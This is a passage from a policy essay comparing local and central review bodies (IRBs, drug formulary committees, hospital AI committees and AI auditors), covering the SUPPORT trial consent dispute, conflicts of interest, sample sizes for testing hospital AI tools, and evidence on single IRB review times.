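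On the other side, 45 physicians, bioethicists and other scholars supported OHRP, as The Hastings Center's *Dozens of Bioethicists Air Views on SUPPORT Study Controversy* describes. Cortés-Puch, Wesley and colleagues (2016), in *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*, later checked the claim about usual care against published practice. They studied 14 intensive care units for newborns, all of which set the upper limit of their target at 92% or more. None used a range as low and narrow as 85–89%. Yet 20 of the 22 SUPPORT forms described the trial's ranges as standard or usual care. (Two of the researchers worked for Public Citizen, which had taken OHRP's side in the dispute.)

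The best evidence against the boards comes from New Zealand, where researchers ran a very similar trial. Their 2005 consent form, written before the results were known, warned parents that too little oxygen for long periods might increase the risk that the baby would not survive. The American researchers had also made death part of their own trial's main outcome. They may not have expected a difference in deaths, as OHRP accepted, but they thought one possible enough to measure. On balance, the American consent forms should have mentioned that possibility.

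The boards belonged to institutions such as Duke, Stanford and Yale, so a shortage of specialists probably doesn't explain why their forms omitted the risk of death. If each of 23 boards had an independent 20% chance of adding that risk, the chance that none would add it is 0.8<sup>23</sup>, or about 0.6%. Either each board's chance was much lower than 20% or the boards tended to make the same mistake. The shared template makes the second explanation plausible. A research compliance director quoted in Relias Media's *SUPPORT study that started controversy was complicated* described an occasional tendency to "group-think" in such trials, when each board takes comfort from the others' approval. A single IRB could not have relied on other boards' approval, but it would have started from the same template.

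The case also reflects poorly on central expertise. OHRP received a complaint in May 2011, after the last baby had joined the trial. The university answered OHRP's questions that August, but OHRP did not begin reviewing the answers until January because it was short of staff. It consulted NIH, which had paid for the trial, but no experts outside HHS. The Inspector General found that OHRP had followed its own procedures, but did not assess whether OHRP's conclusion was right.

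In June 2013, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2013) wrote to the university again, standing by its view that parents should have learned of the risks but conceding that there was "justification for an incomplete understanding" of how the rules applied. It suspended action against the university and promised prompt guidance. OHRP issued a draft in 2014 but did not finalise it, and *Research on Medical Practices (ROMP)* reports that people continued to interpret the rules differently. HHS closed the case in May 2025, 12 years after the original finding, in a letter that cited only the draft.

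A central office can spot a problem that 23 institutional review boards missed and still fail to tell them what to do about it. The Office for Human Research Protections also can't check many boards. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office that they aim for three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA averaged 133 inspections of review boards a year between 2010 and 2021.

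### What a pharmacist's review adds

Formulary committee members are also busy, but a staff pharmacist has already read the trials for them, so they can spend their meeting on a few pages that compare the new drug with the ones they stock.

Spanish committees nearly always followed the report's conclusion when they had one, so an error in the report would usually have become an error in the decision. Schiff, Galanter and colleagues (2012) argued in *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making* that formularies had received plenty of attention for controlling costs but remained underdeveloped as a way to guide good prescribing. They wanted committees to evaluate drugs more critically and in a more standard way, and designed a checklist for this.

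*Selection of medicines in Chilean public hospitals* reports that members of formulary committees did not feel able to challenge specialists in other fields, and found the evidence hard to apply to Chilean conditions. Not challenging specialists weakens a committee badly, because the person asking for a new heart drug is usually a heart specialist. A checklist could help, since a kidney doctor who hesitates to dispute that specialist's view of heart failure can still ask whether the trial compared the new drug with a proper dose of the old one.

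A hospital's AI committee could use similar questions. Members need no training in machine learning to ask whether the developer counted predictions made after doctors had started treatment. But somebody has to find the answer in the developer's documents or the hospital's records, as the pharmacist does for drugs. Hospitals have long employed pharmacists, and manufacturers must run trials before a pharmacist reviews the drug. For many AI tools, the hospital would first have to produce the evidence itself.

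### How many hospitals test their AI

Most American hospitals now have AI to oversee. In 2024, 71% used predictive AI connected to their electronic patient records, according to an October 2026 paper, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Predictive AI estimates what will happen to a patient, such as whether they will develop sepsis. Most of these hospitals used it to predict risks for inpatients or to find outpatients who needed closer attention. Its use was growing fastest in scheduling and billing. Generative AI, which produces new text, has since become more common than predictive AI. Many hospitals use it to draft doctors' notes from recordings of appointments.

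Fewer hospitals test predictive models than use them. In a survey of 2,425 hospitals reported in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026), 61% of those that used predictive models tested accuracy on their own data, and 44% tested for bias. If the 61% figure also held in 2024, about a quarter of all US hospitals were using predictive AI without having checked its accuracy on their own patients. This estimate is rough because the adoption and testing rates come from different surveys.

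Well-resourced health systems tested AI on local data more often than rural hospitals, critical access hospitals (very small and mostly remote) and hospitals in deprived areas. So the hospitals whose patients may differ most from those in a developer's data were less likely to check for a difference. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, from December 2025, also found that evaluation on local data was limited.

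Surveys like these probably make testing look more thorough than it is. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, another study from December 2025, surveyed hospitals on what proportion of their predictive AI they had evaluated locally for accuracy and bias, and what proportion they had monitored after introducing it. It counted a hospital as doing each type of evaluation if it did so for most or all of its tools. This is stricter than a yes-or-no question, but a hospital could still meet the standard by testing each tool on a few dozen patients.

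### What a small hospital can measure

Even a well-trained committee can't measure a tool's accuracy without enough cases. To estimate sensitivity *s* to within a margin *d* on either side, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

*n* = 1.96<sup>2</sup> × *s*(1 − *s*) / *d*<sup>2</sup>

patients who truly have the condition. If the tool catches 80% of cases and the hospital wants to know this to within 5 percentage points, then *n* is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or about 246.

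If a small hospital admits 2,000 patients a year and 2% of them develop the condition, it sees 40 cases a year and needs about six years to reach 246. A hospital with 40,000 admissions a year and the same rate needs less than four months. Epic replaced its sepsis model after four years, so the small hospital could still be testing the old one.

The small hospital could instead test the tool on its old records, if the tool can run on them. But six years ago the hospital had different staff and treatments, and perhaps a different laboratory system. The test would measure the tool's average performance over the period of the records, which may differ from its performance now.

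False alarms are much easier to measure, because most patients don't have the condition. If 90% of those patients correctly get no alert, the same hospital could estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points in about a month. It would learn how much extra work the tool creates for nurses years before it learned how many sick patients the tool misses.

Testing for bias takes even longer. To measure sensitivity with the same precision in a minority group that makes up a tenth of the cases, the hospital would need 246 cases from that group. At four such cases a year, collecting them would take about 60 years.

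A committee does not always need such precision. A small hospital can catch a serious failure within a year, provided that it looks for the patients the tool did not flag. If a developer promises that a tool will catch 80% of cases, the hospital should expect it to catch about 32 of its 40 cases in the first year. If the tool catches only a third, it will find about 13, and that gap is large enough to notice without six years of data. A year of data is not enough to distinguish a tool that catches 80% of cases from one that catches 72%.

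Generative AI creates a different shortage, of staff time to check its output. A hospital that uses AI to draft notes has thousands of them to test, but a person has to compare each one with the recording. If about 5% of notes contain a serious error, a clinician would need to check about 292 to estimate the rate to within 2.5 percentage points, which would take about 49 hours at ten minutes a note. The hospital might have to repeat this whenever the developer changed the model.

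### Sharing people and cases

Ethics boards (IRBs) already share expertise. GAO cites figures showing that about 46% of institutions with accredited research protection programmes, excluding independent IRBs, relied on an outside IRB for more than a tenth of their protocols in 2021. Officials at one hospital told GAO they might send later-stage trials out but keep their own researchers' studies for the hospital's board. Dividing studies this way leaves a small board more time for those where its knowledge of the researchers is most useful.

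Committees can also learn from each other while still making their own decisions. During their study, Caligiuri and colleagues sent the five campuses monthly reports on the quality of their data. Each director could compare local results with the rest because the campuses had first agreed on common definitions. The median time to approve a trial fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third, though the study had no comparison group, so other changes may have helped.

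For AI, hospitals could pool analysts and cases. Ten hospitals like the small one above would together see 400 cases a year and reach 246 in about seven months. A regional centre, perhaps at a university hospital, could write the analysis once and run it on each member's records. Each small hospital would still have to provide someone who understands how its staff enter the data.

Pooling cases gives an average, however, and one of the ten hospitals may differ from the others. Its own result would remain as uncertain as before. The centre could start from the pooled figure and adjust each hospital's estimate only as far as its own cases justify. This works well if the hospitals are broadly similar, which the centre can check by measuring how much more their results vary than chance would produce. Sharing analysts doesn't have this drawback, and it may matter more for a hospital that has never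 tested a tool.

A national regulator is also short of expertise. To find the kind of fault that researchers found in Epic's first sepsis model, it would need people who can examine a model's inputs and trace the timing of hospital records, and developers and large hospitals want to hire the same people. When OHRP, a small office, handled the SUPPORT case, it relied on its own staff and on advice from the agency that had funded the trial. Its staff told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they rarely consult outside experts. An AI regulator that was also short of specialists might end up asking the developer to explain the product under review. It could instead borrow analysts from regional centres, as long as none of them reviewed a tool that their own centre had helped to choose.

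## Who influences local and central reviewers

The analysts who could help a regulator test AI tools mostly work for large hospitals and developers, so they may gain when a tool wins approval. Medicine has the same problem, because drug companies pay many of the doctors who know their products best. Influence can reach a review body through its members' ties to industry, the people who ask for approval, the institution's interest in money and prestige, or the fee an applicant pays for the review.

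### Members with ties to industry

IRB members often have to decide for themselves whether the Common Rule's ban on conflicted reviewers applies to them. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed members of university IRBs in 2005 and found that 36% had financial relationships with industry, according to Klitzman's *Members of the Same Club* (2011). Among members with a conflict, 23% never told their board about it and 19% always voted on the study anyway.

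Campbell and colleagues repeated the survey in 2014. GAO reports that the share of members with conflicts of interest who did not always disclose them had fallen from 45% to 20%. However, 32% still did not always leave the room while the board discussed the study, and 25% had voted on a study despite a conflict. The true figures may be higher, because members reported on their own conduct. In 2009, researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital found that many IRBs did not require members to disclose industry ties at all (Harvard Gazette, *Policies regarding IRB members' industry contacts often lacking*, 2009).

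The improper votes probably changed few decisions. Suppose 11 members vote. One has a tie to the sponsor and always votes to approve, and each of the other ten has an independent 90% chance of approving the study. Six votes are enough to approve, so the conflicted vote changes the outcome only when the others split five to five, which would happen in about one review in 670. If the study is contentious and each of the others is equally likely to approve or refuse, that split happens about one time in four.

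A member with a tie can influence the decision more by speaking than by voting, especially if the others know less about the drug and don't know about the tie. So leaving the room protects the decision better than abstaining.

Friendships and careers can also affect reviews, and no register of payments covers them. One co-chair whom Klitzman interviewed described board members and researchers as "all part of the same club" and compared a meeting to a locker room. On another board, a trainee doctor reviewed protocols from his own department and told his seniors what was wrong with them. Colleagues reminded him that he could step aside, since the department might resent the criticism. Some members compete with the researcher who submitted a study, which can make them too harsh on it.

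### The doctors who ask for a drug

Even a formulary committee made up entirely of disinterested people can make decisions that suit a manufacturer, because it mostly considers drugs that doctors request. Chren and Landefeld (1994), in *Physicians' Behavior and Their Interactions with Drug Companies*, compared all 40 doctors who had requested a new drug at one university hospital between January 1989 and October 1990 with 80 randomly selected doctors who had not. Of the 120 doctors, 105 answered a survey about their contacts with drug companies.

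The odds of having accepted company money to attend or speak at a symposium, or to do research, were 5.1 times as high among doctors who had made a request as among those who had not. For example, if 20% of the other doctors had accepted such money, about 56% of the requesters would have.

Doctors who had met a company's sales representatives also had 13 times the odds of requesting one of that company's drugs, compared with doctors who had not. For doctors who had accepted the company's money, the odds were 19 times as high, though the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 157 because there were so few cases.

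These results don't prove that meetings or money caused the requests. A heart specialist who already wants a new drug may seek out its manufacturer, and companies prefer to pay doctors who like their products. The study also covers only one hospital, more than 30 years ago. Chren and Landefeld studied the doctors who made requests, though people sometimes cite the study as evidence about committee members, as UCSF's *Study finds Medicaid drug selection COI policies vary, may be inadequate* does.

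A committee that judges every request fairly can still favour the drugs that companies promote if doctors request those drugs more often. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and doctors request the promoted one at 30 hospitals and the other at ten. If committees accept 78% of requests, roughly the rate in Spain, about 23 hospitals will stock the promoted drug and eight will stock the other.

### The institution's own interest

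Universities and hospitals receive large sums from the companies whose products they test. Drug and device companies paid US teaching hospitals almost $2 billion in 2021, according to *Pharmaceutical industry payments to NHS trusts in England*, yet researchers have rarely studied the conflicts of interest this may create. Neither the Common Rule nor FDA's regulations require an IRB to manage conflicts arising from its institution's business interests.

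The best-known case is the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The lead researcher and the university both held shares in a company that stood to gain from the work. The university's IRB had approved the trial, so its members were reviewing research that their employer would profit from if the treatment succeeded. This doesn't prove that the shares influenced the board's decision, and FDA had also allowed the trial to go ahead.

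An institution can also use its power to prevent research. One of Klitzman's interviewees said that health policy researchers wanted to find out whether a university's lower-paid employees had the same access to health care as its better-paid ones. The university's leaders blocked the study, citing the confidentiality of health records. The interviewee pointed out that the university would have been at risk if the researchers had found unequal access. The account is anonymous and gives only one side, and the pressure was to refuse a study, but it shows how an institution can present its own interest as concern for participants.

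As a precaution, four of the five university, hospital and other affiliated boards that GAO interviewed bar people who raise research money from serving as members. Some also require a member from outside the institution to attend every meeting. Federal rules, however, let a board vote without its outside member present.

### Reviewers paid by the applicant

An independent IRB doesn't have a hospital's interests to protect, but it depends on paying customers. Almost all of Klitzman's interviewees thought that commercial boards had a financial conflict of interest, and many suspected that these boards had lower standards. The interviewees were members and staff of local boards, which compete with commercial ones, so their suspicion is weak evidence.

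GAO's undercover test of three independent IRBs bears on the suspicion more directly. Its investigators set up a fake company, made up a device to help women heal after surgery and wrote a vague protocol using information from the internet. They also forged a researcher's medical licence and career history. Kutz (2009) reported the boards' responses to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*.

The board that approved the protocol voted unanimously and recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". It had asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. The investigators told the board that FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and nobody at the board checked this in FDA's public database. The protocol mentioned animal tests, but the board never asked for the results.

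The other two boards asked for so much more information that the investigators gave up. A member of one board called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

All three boards were paid reviewers, so payment alone did not decide the result. GAO chose boards with light paperwork requirements and did not send the protocol to any university board for comparison. With only three boards, the true share of independent IRBs that would have approved the protocol could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

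Even a low rate of bad approvals is dangerous if applicants can keep trying new boards. Suppose each board has an independent 5% chance of approving an unsafe study. An applicant who tries ten boards then has about a 40% chance of approval. Careful boards can't prevent this by themselves, because an applicant they reject can go to another board.

The investigators also set up a fake IRB with a mailbox for an address and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it an application to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. HHS registered the fake board. It also accepted the fake device company's formal promise to protect participants, a promise that allows an institution to apply for federal research money. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 such promises a month. OHRP's director said judging whether the boards were adequate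 would take more staff.

The board that approved the device agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed. By then, real research organisations had named it in more than 70 of the assurances they had filed with HHS.

### Two large firms

Central review removes some of these pressures and strengthens others. A distant board does not know the researchers and has no share in the hospital's grants, but a sponsor or lead institution usually chooses it. Independent IRBs reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO's analysis of FDA data. The pandemic may have exaggerated the rise, because it slowed research at universities and hospitals in 2020 and 2021.

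Two firms with private equity owners, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the research reviewed by independent IRBs in 2021, or about 44% of all the research in FDA's data. These shares are approximate because the data cover only drug research and researchers submit them voluntarily. Both firms grew by buying smaller boards. GAO counted 31 organisations running independent IRBs in April 2021, and estimated that only 19 were still doing so when it finished its work.

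Several experts told GAO that profit-seeking boards might approve a study quickly to please a client. The firms that run these boards may have other interests too. Some sell sponsors advice on designing trials, and their investors may also own companies that run trials.

In the firms' defence, one expert told GAO that their staff were well trained and had the resources to do the work, which made people trust their reviews. Two boards without private equity money said that these firms also provided training for the whole field. Consolidation makes it harder to shop for approval. If each board has a 5% chance of giving a bad approval, an applicant who can try only two boards has about a 10% chance of getting one, compared with 40% for ten boards. The owners also have an established business to lose if a scandal drives customers away.

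Nobody has shown whether the large firms protect participants better or worse than local boards. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA found its most serious class of violation in 7% of inspections of independent IRBs, compared with 4% of all inspections. But the most common faults in its warning letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures, which are weak evidence of how well a board makes ethical judgements.

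A few large reviewers are easier for a regulator to watch, but regulators have mostly inspected other boards. Boards at hospitals and health care organisations received 47% of FDA's inspections over those years, although they handled only 7% to 15% of the drug research. FDA does about 133 inspections a year, and each typically covers no more than three protocols. OHRP reviews 30 to 50 studies and one or two board meetings per inspection, but at four routine inspections a year, the top of its target, it would need about 410 years to visit each of the 1,641 organisations it oversees once. OHRP completed its first routine inspection of an independent IRB in 2022 and found violations.

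### Drug committees for a whole state

Members of central committees have industry ties too. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor and disabled Americans, must cover nearly all approved drugs, but most states keep a list of preferred ones. Doctors usually have to fill in extra paperwork to prescribe anything else. A committee of doctors and pharmacists advises on the list, so a company that wins over the committee can gain sales across the state.

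The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, and the broadcaster NPR investigated these committees in 2018. They found that at least three in five of the voting doctors had received meals, travel, fees or other benefits from drug companies. The share among doctors in general was similar, at about half. At least five states also gave committee seats to drug company employees.

One psychiatrist on Arizona's committee had received more than $700,000 from drug companies since 2013. Most of it related to two injectable schizophrenia drugs, which both stayed on the preferred list throughout his time on the committee. He had disclosed this work to state officials, but the other members did not receive copies of the disclosures. The committee held its final discussions in private, so outsiders could not tell whether he had influenced them. A fellow member described him as thoughtful and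 measured. He abstained from voting on the two drugs after reporters asked about them. Kodjak (2018) reported in *Arizona Governor Issues Executive Order Following NPR Investigation* that the governor then ordered changes to the committee.

Nguyen and Bero had already warned in 2013 that states were managing such conflicts poorly. Medical Xpress' *Study examines Medicaid drug selection committees, potential conflicts of interest* (2013) reports that the two researchers could obtain policies for only 27 of 48 programmes. Of those policies, 67% relied on disclosure, 52% let members decide when to step aside, and 15% banned certain ties to industry.

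Federal committees have similar conflicts. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug* examines 34 meetings of a committee that advises FDA on drugs for digestive diseases. At 24 of them, at least one voting member had a financial conflict, and FDA allowed all of these members to vote. Members with conflicts cast about 32% of the votes from 1996 to 2005 but about 10% from 2016 to 2020.

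Slightly more conflicts involved a competitor of the applicant (41 votes) than the applicant itself (33). A rule that covers only ties to the applicant would miss more than half of these conflicts, even though a reviewer with money in a rival company may gain from a refusal.

### What the remedies achieve

Disclosure helps only if someone checks it and acts on it. At a Texas Medicaid meeting in 2017, a doctor said he had no financial disclosures and then praised an antipsychotic drug. Its manufacturer had paid him more than $12,000 over the previous two years, according to Open Payments, the public federal register of company payments to doctors. Yet only one of the 11 IRB organisations that GAO interviewed reported checking its doctors against the register.

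Disclosure rules can also deter useful people. Nirav Shah, then New York State's health commissioner, wrote that burdensome forms had discouraged well-qualified candidates from joining the state's unpaid committees. Committee staff can check a public register themselves, which avoids most of this burden.

When a member steps aside because of a conflict of interest, the committee may lose its only specialist in the subject. As a compromise, the Common Rule still lets that member answer questions, but this works only if somebody else decides who has a conflict. One of Klitzman's interviewees pointed out that a surgeon who is developing a device may not see a conflict until the device earns money.

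Some hospitals limit the contacts that lead to requests. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) compared the prescriptions of 2,126 doctors at 19 teaching hospitals that restricted visits from drug sales representatives between 2006 and 2012 with those of doctors at centres without such limits. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study finds when hospitals limit pharma sales representatives, doctors prescribe more generics*, prescribing changed modestly, and only at some of the centres. The study measured prescribing, not requests to committees, but it suggests that reducing contact has a real though limited effect.

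A regulator can also check the decisions instead of the people who make them. In 2013, HHS OIG's *Gaps in Oversight of Conflicts of Interest in Medicare Prescription Drug Decisions* examined the committees that choose drugs for Medicare's private drug plans. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the inspectors found weak controls but no specific example of a conflict affecting a decision. The agency that runs Medicare replied that it reviewed the plans' drug lists to make sure they were appropriate. Such a review can identify a list that lacks an important drug, but it is less likely to reveal that a committee chose the more expensive of two good drugs.

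Paying a review board the same fee for a refusal as for an approval removes only part of its incentive to approve. Suppose a board charges $5,000 per study and a sponsor sends it 20 studies a year. If the board refuses one, it still earns that $5,000, but it risks losing the other $95,000 if the sponsor moves its business. The firms that GAO interviewed try to shield their board members from this pressure, although company managers still know which clients bring in the money. For example, the firms forbid members to own shares in the company and keep sales staff away from board meetings.

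A stronger remedy is to stop applicants from choosing their reviewer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

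The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the repeat measurements. Also, a second inspector can check whether a pollution reading is correct, but an ethics board's judgement often has no correct answer to check against. A regulator could still test ethics boards as GAO did, by sending them protocols with serious planted faults.

### The same pressures on hospital AI committees

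A hospital's AI committee needs members who understand the tools, and some of those members will have advised a developer or helped start a company. The committee may also want the vendor's staff to attend meetings to explain the product and answer questions, but they should leave before the discussion. Checking for payments would be harder than with drugs. Open Payments covers makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies, so a software company that sells none of these doesn't have to report what it pays a doctor.

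Which tools reach the committee also depends on who promotes them. A doctor who saw a demonstration at a conference may ask for a tool, as doctors ask for drugs. But an AI tool can arrive as a feature of software the hospital already uses, and a manager may switch it on without asking the committee. Drugs rarely enter a hospital this way, since the pharmacy has to buy them. A committee that waits for requests could therefore miss tools from the hospital's largest supplier.

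The hospital's own interest is strongest when it built the tool or holds shares in the company that did. Its committee would then review a colleague's invention and a possible source of income. The hospital could ask another hospital to review the tool, as some universities send a study to an outside IRB when they have a financial tie to the sponsor.

Shared laboratories could avoid some of these conflicts, but they have also caused a dispute. Early members of the Coalition for Health AI, which promoted the laboratories, included large hospital systems and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. Two federal officials had also helped write the 2024 proposal by Shah, Halamka and colleagues. Republican members of Congress objected that year that big companies could judge smaller competitors. In 2025, senior HHS officials took up the objection and said publicly that the coalition did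 not speak for the department.

The critics have a point. The FDA committee's record shows that reviewers with ties to competitors can be as common as those with ties to the applicant, and Microsoft can afford an expensive test more easily than a start-up can. The coalition's defenders can reply that it also includes small companies, and that few people outside hospitals and developers know how to test these tools. The officials also had their own reasons to oppose the laboratories, because their administration wanted less regulation of AI. If the laboratories disappear, many hospitals will have only evidence from the developer, which has the clearest interest in a favorable result.

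The coalition's draft certification rules required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest involving developers. Judging by the drug committees, disclosure won't be enough unless someone can also move a test to a different laboratory.

### Developers and their auditors

The companies that build the most capable general AI systems largely review themselves, testing their own models and deciding when to release them or let staff use them. They employ many of the best-qualified reviewers, who can also see data that no outsider has. But the reviewers' salaries, and often the value of their shares, depend on the company's success.

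Whether leaders can overrule reviewers also matters. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal advisory group assessed a model's risks and safeguards, but the company's leaders made the final decision on release. A university's leaders, by contrast, can't overrule a refusal by their institutional review board.

Outside audits are starting to supplement these internal reviews. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring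 auditors.

Illinois has the first state law requiring large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to undergo annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

An auditor that the developer hires is in much the same position as an independent IRB, but it has fewer possible clients. A large IRB firm can lose one sponsor and still have many others. If an auditor works for two of the six companies in the accord and earns similar fees from each, losing one would cost it half of this income. It may also want to sell other services to the same companies. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year, and Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many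 other services to the public companies they audit.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a better arrangement for AI audits. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a central authority would assign the auditors, pay them a fixed fee and repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would be difficult because there are so few qualified auditors, and some will have worked for the company they are checking. The authority could exclude auditors from checking companies they have worked for, and move each auditor to a different developer after a few years. Moving them every year would waste much of the effort they put into learning a company's systems.

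The authority would also need to see the tests themselves. In Gujarat, a second inspector could take another sample from the same chimney, but an AI developer may change a model within weeks. The auditor would therefore have to record the exact version, the settings and the test questions, and the developer would have to keep that version available.

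## What happened when review was moved to the centre

Since January 2018, hospitals joining an NIH-funded multi-site trial have generally had to accept one ethics board's decision. Supporters expected the change to save time and reduce duplicated work without weakening protection for participants. Researchers have since measured the time fairly often and the duplicated work only roughly, but nobody has measured the effect on protection.

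### Time to approval

An early test took place inside an American trial of two influenza vaccines in heart patients. *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* reports that the 13 sites that accepted a single board's review got approval after a mean of 81 days, against 121 days at the only site that kept its own review. The researchers also compared the 13 sites with a published average of 103 days for academic medical centres, which cuts the apparent saving from 40 days to 22. The 13 sites had agreed to try the new system, so they may have been better prepared for it than other sites.

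*Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* (Goyal, Schibler and colleagues, 2021) had far more data, from nine heart trials at 2,225 sites. Sites using a central board got regulatory approval after a median of 78 days, compared with 165 days for sites using a local one. They enrolled their first patient after 199 days, compared with 287 for sites using a local board.

These trials began between 2004 and 2012, before any mandate, so the two groups of sites probably differed in other ways. A private practice with no board of its own may start quickly no matter who reviews the study. The timing of contracts also suggests that review explains only part of the 88-day gap in enrolment. About half the sites signed their contract before they had approval, then waited a median of 30 more days for it. A faster board could have saved those sites about a month, or more if they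 had delayed negotiating until approval had progressed.

The few independent IRBs that GAO interviewed started reviews and approved studies sooner than other boards. Four started about a week after submission, while three boards at universities and other institutions took three to eight weeks to start. The difference is in how fast each board works, so a trial at a single hospital would gain just as much from a quick board.

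By contrast, central review was slower in the European brain injury study. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports a median of 138 days to approval with central review and 50 days with local review. Central review took several forms, and the delay depended heavily on what the local board did afterwards.

| Route to approval | Countries | Centres with data | Median days |
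|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Local board only | 7 | 10 | 50 |
| Central board whose approval covered the whole country | 5 | 16 | 98 |
| Central board, then a short local check, mainly of feasibility | 2 | 15 | 104 |
| Central board, then a full local review | 4 | 17 | 189 |

No country used both systems, so differences between central and local review could also reflect differences between countries, such as Germany and Italy on the central side and Serbia and Spain on the local side. Serbia and Romania had one centre each, and both got approval in a day. Without them, the local median rises from 50 days to about 61. France's seven centres count as seven results, although they all waited 98 days for the same decision. Counting each country once still leaves a gap, with about 140 days for central review and 39 for local, but there are only 18 countries and they differ in law, staffing and habits.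 In Norway and Denmark, researchers' own delays accounted for about two-thirds of the time to central approval.

The study can't show that central review is slower in itself. The difference between 98 and 189 days is more useful, because it suggests that a central review saves little time if each hospital then repeats it.

*The efficiency of single institutional review board review* compares three newer trials with two older ones at the same six American sites in a reproductive medicine network. With a single board, the mean time for initial review and approval fell from 66.7 days to 24. But the whole process became longer, at 111 or 123 days, because every institution still had to approve some components itself, most often the wording of the consent form.

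Review by a single board also makes hospitals wait for one another. Forty separate boards can work at the same time, but a single board usually approves the main protocol before it adds the other sites. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial in which approval took 11 months at the first hospital and then averaged one month at each later hospital, whose shorter waits depended on the first approval.

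Review time may depend as much on which hospitals take part as on which review system they use. Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study*, followed 85 sites that could either review the study locally or rely on a single board. The board's approval took 103 days longer for sites affiliated with major research universities than for others. Arranging to rely on the board or getting local approval took 129 days less in the Midwest than in the South.

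Better administration can also save time without a central board. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* describes a study at 48 Veterans Affairs facilities. The median time to approval fell from 255 days to 94 between two phases of recruitment, and the researchers mainly credited an experienced IRB specialist they added to the coordinating centre. Most of the delay came from the facilities' research committees, while the ethics boards needed only two to four weeks. What the researchers learned in the first phase may also have helped, but the reduction is larger than any the influenza study found.

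### Work that stays at the hospital

A hospital that accepts another board's decision still has to know what research is happening on its wards. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a March 2022 workshop of ethics review leaders. Most institutions that relied on an outside board still required their researchers to submit the study internally. Some did only a short administrative check, while others in effect did a second full review.

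Some local work is unavoidable, because the hospital still has to check that its researchers are competent and that its pharmacy and nurses can do the work a study requires. Other committees review radiation, biosafety and conflicts of interest, and they often receive their files through the ethics board's software. If a researcher stopped sending studies to the local ethics office, those committees might never learn of the studies.

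Corneli, McKenna and colleagues (2023), in *Stakeholder Reflections on Implementing the National Institutes of Health's Policy*, interviewed 34 researchers, coordinators and administrators about the change. Some thought it had reduced duplication, but more thought it had not simplified review and had created new inefficiencies. They blamed unclear roles, heavier workloads and missing systems. One coordinator said that "the policy far preceded the infrastructure", in interview quotations published alongside the study (Corneli and McKenna, 2023).

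According to the quotations, hospitals that relied on another institution's board skipped the ethics review and could spend more time on their own riskier studies, while the reviewing institutions took on more work. One had moved three full-time employees from other work. Another reviewed a low-risk study at 50 sites, each of which wanted its own consent form, so one amendment could mean changing 50 documents. Some sites kept the privacy review because of unusual state laws, and in one example each of 15 sites still needed a separate radiation safety check.

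Central review also burdened researchers. One official worried, as Hurley had, that a researcher with many studies would have to learn many boards' procedures. The lead researcher of a trial becomes a go-between for the single board and every site, a job few research teams have the training or staff to do.

These interviews took place soon after the policy began, so some of the trouble may have been temporary. Data from the Trial Innovation Network, which runs single review through three university boards, partly support this. Johnson and colleagues report that the median time between inviting a site to rely on the network's board and receiving the site's application fell from 147 days in 2018 to 95 in 2021. The board then needed only 12 to 14 days to approve the site, about an eighth of the roughly 108 days a site spent on the process in 2021, so speeding up the board further would hardly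 shorten the process.

The slow part of central review is getting institutions to agree and to prepare their information. Harvard Catalyst's *The Essentials of Single IRB Review* reports a median of eight days to settle agreements to rely on a review board, across more than 300 COVID-19 studies on SMART IRB's online system. Harvard Catalyst helps run that system, and the figure covers only the agreements, but it suggests that hospitals can do this step quickly when they treat it as urgent.

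Roles are least clear when something goes wrong. The single board can suspend a study, but only the researcher's employer can discipline the researcher. The two may also disagree about what counts as a serious breach. Green and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring researchers to report unexpected problems promptly. One institution may interpret "promptly" as 24 hours, another as five business days and a third as ten calendar days, so a nurse working on three trials could face all three deadlines.

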